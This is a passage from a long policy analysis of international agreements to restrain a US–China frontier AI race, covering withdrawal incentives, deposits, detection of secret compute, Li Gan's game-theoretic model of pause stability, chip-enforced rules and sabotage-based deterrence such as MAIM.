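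Abecassis and colleagues set no terms for withdrawal, and neither do Goldstein and Salib. The outcomes of withdrawal shown in the table are therefore inferences from how each project is meant to work.

| Project | What a member would lose by leaving | What it could take with it |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership of mid-sized economies | Guaranteed access to later models, shared computing power | Staff, shared research findings, its own data centres, perhaps model weights |
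| CERN for AI | Votes, a share of the income, use of the most restricted models | Staff, methods, published models, perhaps licensed models and any site on its soil |
| US–China laboratory | The other country's researchers and money, later joint models | Staff, methods, its version of the current model, computing power at home |

Mid-sized economies would lose the most by leaving, because they can't afford to compete alone. But an agreement depends most on keeping the United States and China in, and they would lose the least by leaving.

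A laboratory could give members more to lose by leaving if it kept its model weights at sites that no single member controls and let members use the models only as a service. Juijn and colleagues recommend central control of the weights and occasional tests of employees' integrity. But researchers from a country that left would still know what they had learned. A superpower would also hesitate to let its army depend on a service that its rival could help to switch off.

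### Deposits

A deposit is easier to take away than knowledge, because a member pays it before having a chance to cheat. In 2009 the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a two-step scheme for groups that no authority can force to cooperate. Each member first decides whether to pay a deposit. If anyone refuses, those who paid get their money back and nobody is bound. If everyone pays, members who then do their part get their deposits back, and the rest lose theirs.

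Suppose each of the two countries in the RAND example pays a deposit of 13 and gets it back only if it shows restraint. Losing the deposit has the same effect as the penalty of 13 described earlier, so each country does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does. Both also have a reason to pay the deposit, because each can then expect 70. If either refuses, the agreement never starts and they race, which leaves each with an expected 65.

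The deposit has to be larger if cheating might go unnoticed. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would need to be 26 to have the same effect.

A forfeited deposit, unlike a ban on chip exports, still hurts when a project is discovered too late to stop. Suppose A had paid a deposit of 30 before starting its hidden project, and would lose it whenever B found out, early or late. If B always finds out in the end, success is worth 60 − 30 = 30 to A, and early discovery leaves it 20 + 30 = 50 worse off. The chance of early discovery needed to deter A falls from 75% to 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. A penalty of 30 that applied only after early discovery would lower it to about 55%.

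Very high stakes would require deposits so large that few governments could tie up the money. If coming first in the RAND example were worth 600 instead of 100, the deposit would have to exceed 112, more than a third of what each country could expect from mutual restraint.

### Who would hold the money

Neither rival could safely hold the other's deposit. If B held A's money and kept whatever A forfeited, B would profit from falsely accusing A of breaking the agreement. A bank in a third country could hold both deposits and release them when independent inspectors or judges said so. Forfeited money could go into a fund that neither rival controls.

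Iran and the United States did something similar in 1981. Under their settlement of the hostage crisis, $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank to pay Americans' claims against Iran, and a tribunal in The Hague decided which claims to pay. The arrangement shows that two hostile governments can agree on neutral parties to hold money and settle disputes over it. However, the sum was small by the standards of AI, and it secured payment of debts rather than a promise to hold back a technology.

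The European Union's experience is less encouraging. Its budget rules have long allowed it to demand a deposit from a euro country that keeps running an excessive deficit, and to turn the deposit into a fine if the deficit persists. In 2003, when France and Germany were at risk of penalties, the finance ministers put the procedure on hold. No government seems to have ever paid such a deposit. The money would have come due only after a country had broken the rules and other governments had voted to demand it, so an AI agreement would do better to collect deposits at the start.

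China might refuse to send a large deposit to any bank within reach of American or European sanctions. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. A deposit in gold might be more acceptable, if both rivals could agree on a country they trusted to hold it.

No binding agreement on frontier AI exists, so no country has paid a deposit to secure one. Neither Abecassis and colleagues nor Goldstein and Salib include deposits in their proposals for joint projects.

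### Owning part of a rival's success

Countries could also own shares in each other's AI companies or pool some of their AI income, so that they would lose less by coming second. In the RAND example, coming first was worth 100 and coming second 40. If the winner gave the loser 18, the values would be 82 and 58. A country racing against a restrained rival would then gain 0.2 × 24, or 4.8, slightly less than the shared danger of 5, so restraint would be better.

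The shareholder system that Juijn and colleagues suggest is the closest the European plan comes to this. The laboratory would sell licences and access to its models, and members would reinvest the income or use it to lower taxes. Smaller countries would benefit, while larger ones would still have a reason to invest more. The system divides one laboratory's income fairly among partners, but it doesn't give rivals a stake in each other's companies, and Juijn and colleagues don't propose that a violator forfeit its shares.

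Countries are also racing for more than income. Suppose half of the 60-point difference between coming first and second is money and half is military advantage. Even if the countries split the money equally, a difference of 30 remains, and racing brings a gain of 0.2 × 30, or 6, which is more than 5. The winner could also refuse to pay what it owed, unless the loser held something the winner still valued.

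### When sharing helps a cheater

Sharing technology can make cheating more rewarding. Suppose B's models would also help A's hidden project, raising its value to A from 60 to 90. If getting caught would lose A 40 in future benefits on top of the 20 it would lose anyway, the chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating would be 90 / (90 + 60), or 60%, down from 75% without sharing. If B had handed over everything at the start, A would have no future benefits to lose, so the chance needed would rise to 90 / (90 + 20), or 82%, and sharing would have weakened the agreement.

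Nuclear history gives some reason to worry that sharing a technology's benefits can help countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons. One of the studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of help persuaded some countries to sign. The danger seems to come mainly from sharing without conditions.

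An AI agreement could make sharing safer by giving members the products of advanced AI, such as medicines, before the systems themselves. It could also give members only older models, or only access over the internet. These benefits are worth less than full access to the systems, so a country that wants to build its own frontier AI may not think they justify holding back.

A joint project can also make a race more dangerous by adding another competitor, as in the racing models described earlier. Abecassis and colleagues explicitly want their partnership to challenge American and Chinese dominance. They argue that it would push others towards responsible development, because researchers who care about safety would prefer to work there. That might happen, but a third frontier developer that accepted no limits would make a cap harder to negotiate.

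The same problem affects the US–China laboratory. Goldstein and Salib think both countries would feel secure as long as their laboratory remained the best in the world, but their proposal doesn't forbid other frontier projects. Suppose each country puts 100 into the laboratory, one secretly spends another 50 on its own project, and results grow in line with spending. That country would have 250 worth of results and its rival 200, a lead of 25%. If they had raced separately, the extra 50 would have given it a 50% lead, with 150 against 100. Pooling halves the lead, but 25% could still be enough to win a decisive race. To prevent this, the two governments would have to ban frontier work outside the laboratory and let inspectors look for it, much as they would under a cap.

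## How quickly must a secret programme be found for a penalty to deter it?

Inspectors have to find a secret AI project while the other side can still do something about it. A secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit is called a breakout, and the response window is the time from the start of a breakout until a response can no longer restore the balance. Inspectors who usually need eight months to find a project are useful if the window is a year, but if it shrinks to six months, they will mostly find projects that have already succeeded.

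In a new working paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how long this window might be during a pause in frontier AI, and when two rivals would still choose to keep the pause. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, then checked the output himself. He chose the payoffs for illustration because no evidence shows what governments would gain from breaking such an agreement. The dates below therefore show how the problem works and don't forecast how long a real agreement would last.

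### Plan A

The pause that Gan has in mind is part of Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The research group offers the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI systems reach the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

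The plan relies on counting chips, so neither country has to trust the other. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, says the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. The group estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% and used them for a military AI project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

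The plan would also penalise a country for withdrawing openly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold remote off switches for the other's new chips. The countries could also build new data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them with less risk of starting a world war. Neither method would affect hidden chips.

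The pause is deliberately temporary. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a permanent one would probably collapse within years or decades, and the risk that someone would develop superintelligence in secret would grow the longer it lasted. Gan's model quantifies a risk of this kind.

### Four outcomes

In Gan's game, two countries have agreed to pause, and each decides whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. If only one advances and its rival discovers this in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the two race. Each country receives one of four payoffs.

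| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

These figures come from simpler assumptions. Two countries each value survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and they share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks out.

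This is a prisoner's dilemma unless there is monitoring, in which case the basic test from the start applies. The gain from a successful breakout, G, is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. The loss if the breakout is discovered in time, L, is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Complying is worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

That is far below the 75% in the first example, where G was three times L. Here G is less than half of L because the rival's decision to restart is already a substantial penalty, since it begins a race that is expensive and dangerous for the cheater too.

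A 32% chance of detection deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but if a government cheated anyway, its breakout would have about a 68% chance of succeeding. A leader who overestimated the value of control, or underestimated the inspectors, might well try. Reducing the success rate to 10% would require about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's prices would cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

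Gan's game has no punishment beyond the restart, so the extra penalty in this example is not from the paper. If other states imposed an extra loss of 1.5 on a country caught in time, perhaps through trade restrictions or a forfeited deposit, L would rise to 3.0 and the required chance of timely detection would fall to 0.7 / 3.7, or about 19%. This assumes that other states would impose the penalty, which is doubtful if the cheater is close to decisive AI.

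### From chances to months

To turn these chances into times, Gan assumes that monitors are equally likely to find a secret project in every month it runs. If they make an average of m findings a month and the response window is w months, the chance that they find the project in time is

q = 1 − e^(−m × w).

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of discovery requires m to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. Inspectors this slow could still deter a secret programme, because about a third of discoveries would come within the first year.

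The table applies the same formula to the two cases above and to two from the first section. The average time is w divided by −ln(1 − q).

| Case | Chance of timely detection needed | Average time to detection, 12-month window | Average time to detection, 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs with an extra penalty of 1.5 | 19% | 57 months | 29 months |
| Gan's payoffs | 32% | 31 months | 16 months |
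| G of 60, L of 20 | 75% | 9 months | 4 months |
| G of 600, L of 20 | 97% | 3.5 months | 1.7 months |

The payoffs matter more than the length of the window. Halving the window halves the time inspectors can take, but they have only about a ninth as much time in the last row as in the second. So if leaders think a breakout would bring permanent dominance, inspectors would have to find most secret projects within a few months.

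### Who would pay for the monitoring

More monitoring always deters better, but it also costs more. In Gan's game, the two countries agree on an amount of monitoring, m, before the pause begins, and each pays 27 × m. Joining is worth 2.5 minus that cost, while refusing leads to the race, which is worth 1.0. A country will therefore join only if monitoring costs it no more than 1.5. This is the participation constraint again, with inspections as the drawback of membership.

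At the start of the pause, deterrence lowers the value of joining for each country by 27 × 0.032, or about 0.86, to about 1.64. That is still comfortably more than racing is worth. The most monitoring both countries would accept would give a 49% chance of timely detection with a 12-month window. If either government insisted on a 90% chance, neither country would want to join.

A penalty helps because it partly replaces inspections. With the extra loss of 1.5, each country gives up about 0.47 instead of 0.86 to deter a breakout at the start. False alarms, which Gan assumes never happen, would cancel some of that benefit. If inspectors wrongly accused a compliant country 10% of the time, its expected loss would be 0.3 with a total L of 3.0, and the required chance of detection would rise from 19% to 27%.

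The cost of monitoring is as uncertain as the payoffs. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $20 billion data centre, the increase would be $20 million to $200 million, which seems small beside the stakes. A harder problem may be that inspectors could learn military or commercial secrets, as they could have under the Baruch Plan. Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring, not this risk.

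### Why the window shrinks

Of Gan's two countries, the follower is six months behind the leader, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project. If the leader stopped and the follower continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

The follower needs the extra time because it gains less from copying the leader as the gap narrows. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader, for example by copying published methods, and the rest from its own research. Copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it closes 10.6 points of a 100-point gap but only about 2 points of a 20-point gap. The follower must therefore close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, which is slow.

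Neither country improves its AI during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. Compute keeps growing, however, and Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out two years into the pause therefore has 16 times as much compute to close the same gap. In his model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research runs four times as fast as it would have at the start of the pause.

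| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it | Highest chance of timely detection both would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 27% |

The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 by month 24, when deterrence costs more than the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating. The cost equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is about 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would rather race than pay for them. Plan A's pause is more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

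A fixed deadline for inspectors would hide this problem. Suppose the agreement required them to find any secret project within ten months. That would be soon enough at the start, but a year later the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still be too late. The visible gap in capability would be the same on both dates, so a government that watched only the gap would see no reason to worry.

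### Making the agreement last longer

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time to see which of them move the date most.

| Change | Cooperation holds until |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Countries need one month to respond to a finding | Month 14.8 |
| Countries need two months to respond | Month 10.9 |
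| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |

In the game, cooperation can last until month 31.8 at the latest, because after that Gan's 36-month pause would end before a secret project could catch up. Adding the penalty of 1.5 would also make cooperation last until then, because deterrence would need a window of only about 3.8 months. On these numbers, a penalty equal to the gain from cooperation helps about as much as halving the price of inspections.

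Governments could slow the fall in catch-up time by limiting the growth of compute. In Gan's equations, the catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because the follower's research capacity grows, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would keep it constant. But a freeze would also restrict ordinary AI services, which need chips too, and it wouldn't stop people from finding more efficient algorithms. The essay on Plan A warns that today's giant training runs may one day fit on university hardware, which would make an agreement between distrustful countries impossible.

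Under matched safety research, the agreement would require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and let inspectors confirm it. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that this would cut the remaining risk of catastrophe by about a third. He applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, which lowers it to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. G falls to 0.6 and L rises to 1.6, so the required chance of detection drops from 32% to about 27%, and each country becomes willing to pay more for monitoring. Countries that fear AI accidents would want this research anyway, so it may be easier to negotiate than a penalty.

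### When the rivals are closer

A follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement would never start at the baseline price. It could start at half that price, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

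The less compute the follower has, the less far behind in capability it has to be for an agreement to start. If it learned nothing from the leader and had half the leader's compute, it would have to be at least 7.3 months behind. With a quarter of the compute, 4.9 months would be enough. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that China has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States, and for that ratio the formula gives a threshold of about 4.3 months. Epoch AI's estimate of four months between the best open and closed models would put the gap between the two countries just below that threshold, while Trump's claim of at least a year would put it well above. These comparisons are rough, but they show that an agreement could depend on a difference of a few months that nobody has measured well.

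If the two countries have equal capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Whether an agreement can start, and how long it holds, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan finds that no agreement can start if a six-month lead is decisive. If the lead must be 12 months, cooperation holds until month 12.4, and if it must be 18 months, until month 22.8.

The deadline for finding a secret programme also depends on how both countries expect an open race to end. If they expect the leader to win 55% of the control instead of 50%, the deadline moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60%, it moves to month 2.9. The follower gains less from a pause that preserves its weaker position, so it is more tempted to break out. In this respect, a stronger American lead would make an agreement harder to keep, although it would also give the United States more time to respond.

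### How danger affects the threat to restart

Discovery deters a cheater only if its rival would respond to a breakout by restarting its own AI development. In the game, the rival would restart, because restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But racing is much more dangerous in Gan's separate simulation of AI development, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader who believed that figure would rather let the cheater go ahead than join the race, and no amount of monitoring could deter a cheater who knew this.

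Safety research during the pause would gradually make a race more survivable, so on those numbers the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. At the baseline price of monitoring, the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately. Even at half the monitoring price, it lasts only until month 5.3. The game's 18.9-month result therefore depends on a race being dangerous enough to make cooperation valuable, but not too dangerous to be an acceptable response.

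Gan also has to assume that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that pauses for the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts with much more compute and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would gain little by breaking out. The assumption is more reasonable if a country could use a temporary lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

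The model also covers only a single round of decisions. Countries that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating, so the agreement could last longer. Gan acknowledges that false alarms and investment decisions could make it end sooner.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Another way to deter a breakout is to make it less useful. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement is more stable when a country that breaks it gets only a small head start. In the RAND model, too, racing alone wasn't worthwhile when it only slightly raised a country's chance of coming first.

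The processors proposed for AI chips could enforce a set of rules, which members would update together, as well as prove what the chips have done. If the processors only reported, a country that left the agreement could presumably begin forbidden training the same day, on the same chips. If they enforced the rules, the country would first have to defeat the protections, and the devices would disable themselves if they detected tampering. If this took three months and the rival could see it happening, a six-month window would become nine months, and the monitoring needed for deterrence would fall by a third.

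Both governments would have to trust the device, though. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and the built-in processor could contain a similar hidden flaw. They suggest that the two sides design it together and justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results. Using two processors might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

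They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, while a very reliable one would take longer. They also want an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centres, to keep track of chips that lack the processor. A cheater's best chance would then probably be to use unregistered chips.

### How soon would a hidden project be noticed?

The biggest AI sites are easy to find when nobody is hiding them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates their computing capacity from land records, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one independent check among several. Intelligence agencies have better sources than these researchers, but a government with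 a secret site would also do more to conceal it than a company that applies for permits.

Electricity use can also help reveal a secret programme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, need about 130 megawatts. Only about 500 data centres in the world drew more than 10 megawatts in 2023, so a site of that size would stand out. But electricity use is becoming less revealing, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 32 megawatts after three years. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff can expose a programme however little electricity it uses, so they become more important over time.

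*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) combines these methods and concludes that hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Records link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, and it does not imply that one exists. Plan A's lower figure of 1.5% assumes that both governments help with the search.

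Those percentages affect the length of the response window. The 4.4-month catch-up time for a follower that matches the leader's compute assumes that the follower can use its whole programme in secret. Suppose instead that inspectors control all but 1.5% of its chips, and it puts all of those into research. Gan's leader, at full speed, devotes half of its compute to research, so the secret project would have 3% as much research compute and, by the square-root rule, about 17% of the speed. By his formula, catching up would take about 17 months if the project learned nothing from the leader and its hidden stock grew as fast as everyone else's. If it hid 5% of its chips, it would need about 11 months. Tracing chips slows a secret project, so it can deter cheating even if inspectors never find the site.

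These times are much shorter than the decade in Plan A, mainly because the estimates use different endpoints. Gan measures how long a follower needs to overtake a rival that has stopped. The AI Futures Project measures how long a small hidden project needs to reach AI so powerful that the other side can't recover. Which measure matters depends on what a country could do with a modest lead, which is unknown.

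There seems to be no good public estimate of how many months it would take anyone to notice a large hidden project. The closest is the AI Futures Project's judgement that a covert project in its scenario has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough. If that is right, the chance of failure is above 90%, which would deter cheating even if G were nine times L, but would not quite deter a country that saw a gain of 600 and a loss of 20. The estimate comes from the people who designed the plan, and it assumes that most of their inspections already work.

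A commenter on the group's blog objects that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down. But China would also get that benefit by complying, so it makes joining more attractive without adding to G. The objection is stronger if discovery comes late and the only consequence is that the pause ends. China would then have kept its project running while the United States paused, and L would be close to zero.

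Responding to a secret project also takes time after it is found. Officials have to decide whether missing chips are a bookkeeping error, persuade their leaders, and restart their own programme, which may have lost staff. The slow American response to the suspicions about Megaspeed suggests that this can take many months. In Gan's example, a delay of only five months would leave almost no time in which the agreement could hold. It could hold only while the follower needed at least 11.9 months to catch up, and even on the first day of the pause the follower needs only 12.

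## Would penalties on a country close to decisive AI be large and credible enough?

Detecting a secret project in time won't stop it if the government behind it would rather accept the penalties. A government might accept almost any economic loss along the way if it expected AI to bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could resist it afterwards. Once it had won, it might not need its trading partners. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This slogan is not an estimate of G, but a leader who believed it would be unlikely to stop developing AI because of a 4% tariff.

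In Gan's game, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 if it is discovered in time. Suppose a government instead puts the gain at 20, an invented figure that isn't Gan's. Deterring it would then take a 93% chance of timely detection, or 20 / (20 + 1.5). If inspectors can manage only a 50% chance, the loss has to equal the gain, so other states would have to add a penalty of 18.5 to the existing 1.5. That added penalty is more than seven times the 2.5 that the whole pause is worth to each country.

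A government that simply expects AI to be valuable is easier to deter than one that wants sole control and sees little value in sharing it, perhaps because it doesn't trust its rival to go on sharing. The 93% applies only to the latter. In Gan's formula, if full control is worth more, so is the half share that each country keeps under the pause and would risk in a race. Each extra unit of value from full control raises G by 0.35 and L by 0.15, so the chance of detection needed never exceeds 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 70%, however valuable control is.

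### Before and after success

Suppose B discovers A's project when A needs four more months, and B needs six months to restart its own programme and restore the balance. Sanctions that reduced A's payoff by 2 a month would reduce it by 8 before A won. A would then collect its 20 and could probably ignore the sanctions. An attack or a chip cut-off that halved the project's speed might cost A much less, but it would extend the four months to eight, giving B time to restore the balance.

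Slowing the project is deterrence by denial, because it makes the project more likely to fail. Sanctions are deterrence by punishment, which is meant to leave the cheater worse off even if the project succeeds. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on threats against AI projects, notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate. But denial may not deter a cheater unless it makes failure almost certain.

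Cutting off rented computing power is a form of denial and works immediately, while tariffs, frozen assets and forfeited deposits are punishment. A deposit looked useful in the earlier example because A would lose it even if B discovered the project too late, but that advantage disappears if winning lets A demand its money back. Punishment still matters to a country whose project fails, because that country must still deal with everyone it cheated. Punishment therefore adds to L but doesn't make failure more likely.

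### Three threats

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a threat based on sabotage. They expect that if either the United States or China pursued an AI project that could leave the other helpless, the other would disable it, and they want both governments to make this threat stable enough to rely on. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

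*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of the MIRI team's agreement, which the two superpowers would lead. Under another plan, middle powers (countries that can't win an AI race or stop the superpowers on their own) would form a coalition to try to deter both superpowers.

| | MIRI team's agreement | Middle-power coalition | MAIM |
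|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Training above a compute limit, or other banned work, anywhere | Dangerous AI research outside an agreed inspection system | A project that could upset the balance of power |
| Who responds | Any member, with a review afterwards by a council that begins with the United States and China | All members together | The rival superpower |
| With what | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes | Export bans, sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation, with force in extreme cases | Covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then strikes, possibly on targets unrelated to AI |
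| Why others might believe it | Members agree in advance that superintelligence threatens them all, and promise not to retaliate | Members fix the penalties in advance and share the cost | The rival fears for its own survival |

### Drawing the line early enough

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because a country knows when someone has attacked it with nuclear weapons. AI progress has no equally clear trigger. Hendrycks has suggested that it could be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

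MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could respond. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and further work after training can make it more capable. Foreign spies have to judge all this from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit.

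Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it would need those inspections to detect.

A red line can have some effect without being exact. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of Russian drones and jets near NATO airspace. Nobody has said exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but Russia is probably more careful than it would be if NATO would never shoot. Delaney adds that a state could make its limits clear by starting with small attacks. That would work well against a hesitant government, but if the government thinks it is months from winning, each small attack uses up time the attacker may not have.

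MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. Similarly, the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored building. Members would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent.

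These numbers are consistent at first, since sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. But the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling roughly threefold a year. If that continued for four years, the same sixteen chips could then reach the same capability in about 18 days.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that makes AI more efficient. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. This would probably expose large secret projects, but they admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

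### Would an attack stop the project?

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, is the best-known case of sabotage against a weapons-related programme. MIRI estimates that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of an AI project's chips and progress slowed in proportion, a 12-month project would take about 13.5 months. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In the war games that MIRI's essay draws on, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but the projects continued more slowly.

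Delaney thinks a determined attacker could do more. Most AI compute is in a few large sites, and moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money. An attacker could also plant hidden flaws in a rival's models, or merely claim to have, which might make the rival hesitate to use them militarily. A nuclear explosion high above a country could damage its power grid and data centres badly enough to set AI back by years. But few governments would choose that over a negotiated limit, and other governments may not believe a threat to do it.

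Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also allow for attacks on targets beyond AI projects. If sabotage can only delay a rival, deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of these wider attacks. MIRI argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would then depend on punishment, which carries a much greater risk of war.

The MIRI team's own agreement, which relies on cyberattacks and air strikes as a last resort, has the same weakness. Its advantage is that members would act earlier. They could sabotage an illegal cluster at the first sign of it and repeat the sabotage many times before the project became dangerous, whereas a six-week delay does little against a project that is nearly finished. Members would still have to be willing to start while the danger looked remote.

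### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Suppose A's success would do B 20 units of harm, and an attack has an even chance of preventing it. Attacking then prevents 10 units of harm on average. If a nuclear war would do B 100 units of harm, the attack makes sense only if its risk of starting one is below 10%. A leader who believed A's project might fail anyway, or that B could catch up by stealing the finished model, would accept even less risk.

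Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Officials who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that either government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

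Delaney estimates probabilities for a case in which China threatens an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay the project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than fight. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney acknowledges that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. But an American president who accepted his estimates would have little reason to treat sabotage as a near-certain consequence of racing.

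Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to MAIM's critics that no superpower would stay passive while its rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, so governments should prepare to make them less dangerous. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* lists measures for this, including clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

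Some steps that would make sabotage safer would also make AI less secure. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want data centres to have the strongest protection against hackers, because weaker protection would let rivals see more of what was going on and stop it without missiles. It would also let spies or criminals steal a powerful model.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, Stuxnet, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for their last resort, an attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months after the 2025 strikes, which suggests that the earlier strikes hadn't resolved the dispute. These cases make the threat of attack quite believable against a middle-sized country outside the agreement, but they are little evidence of whether it would be believable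 against China or the United States.

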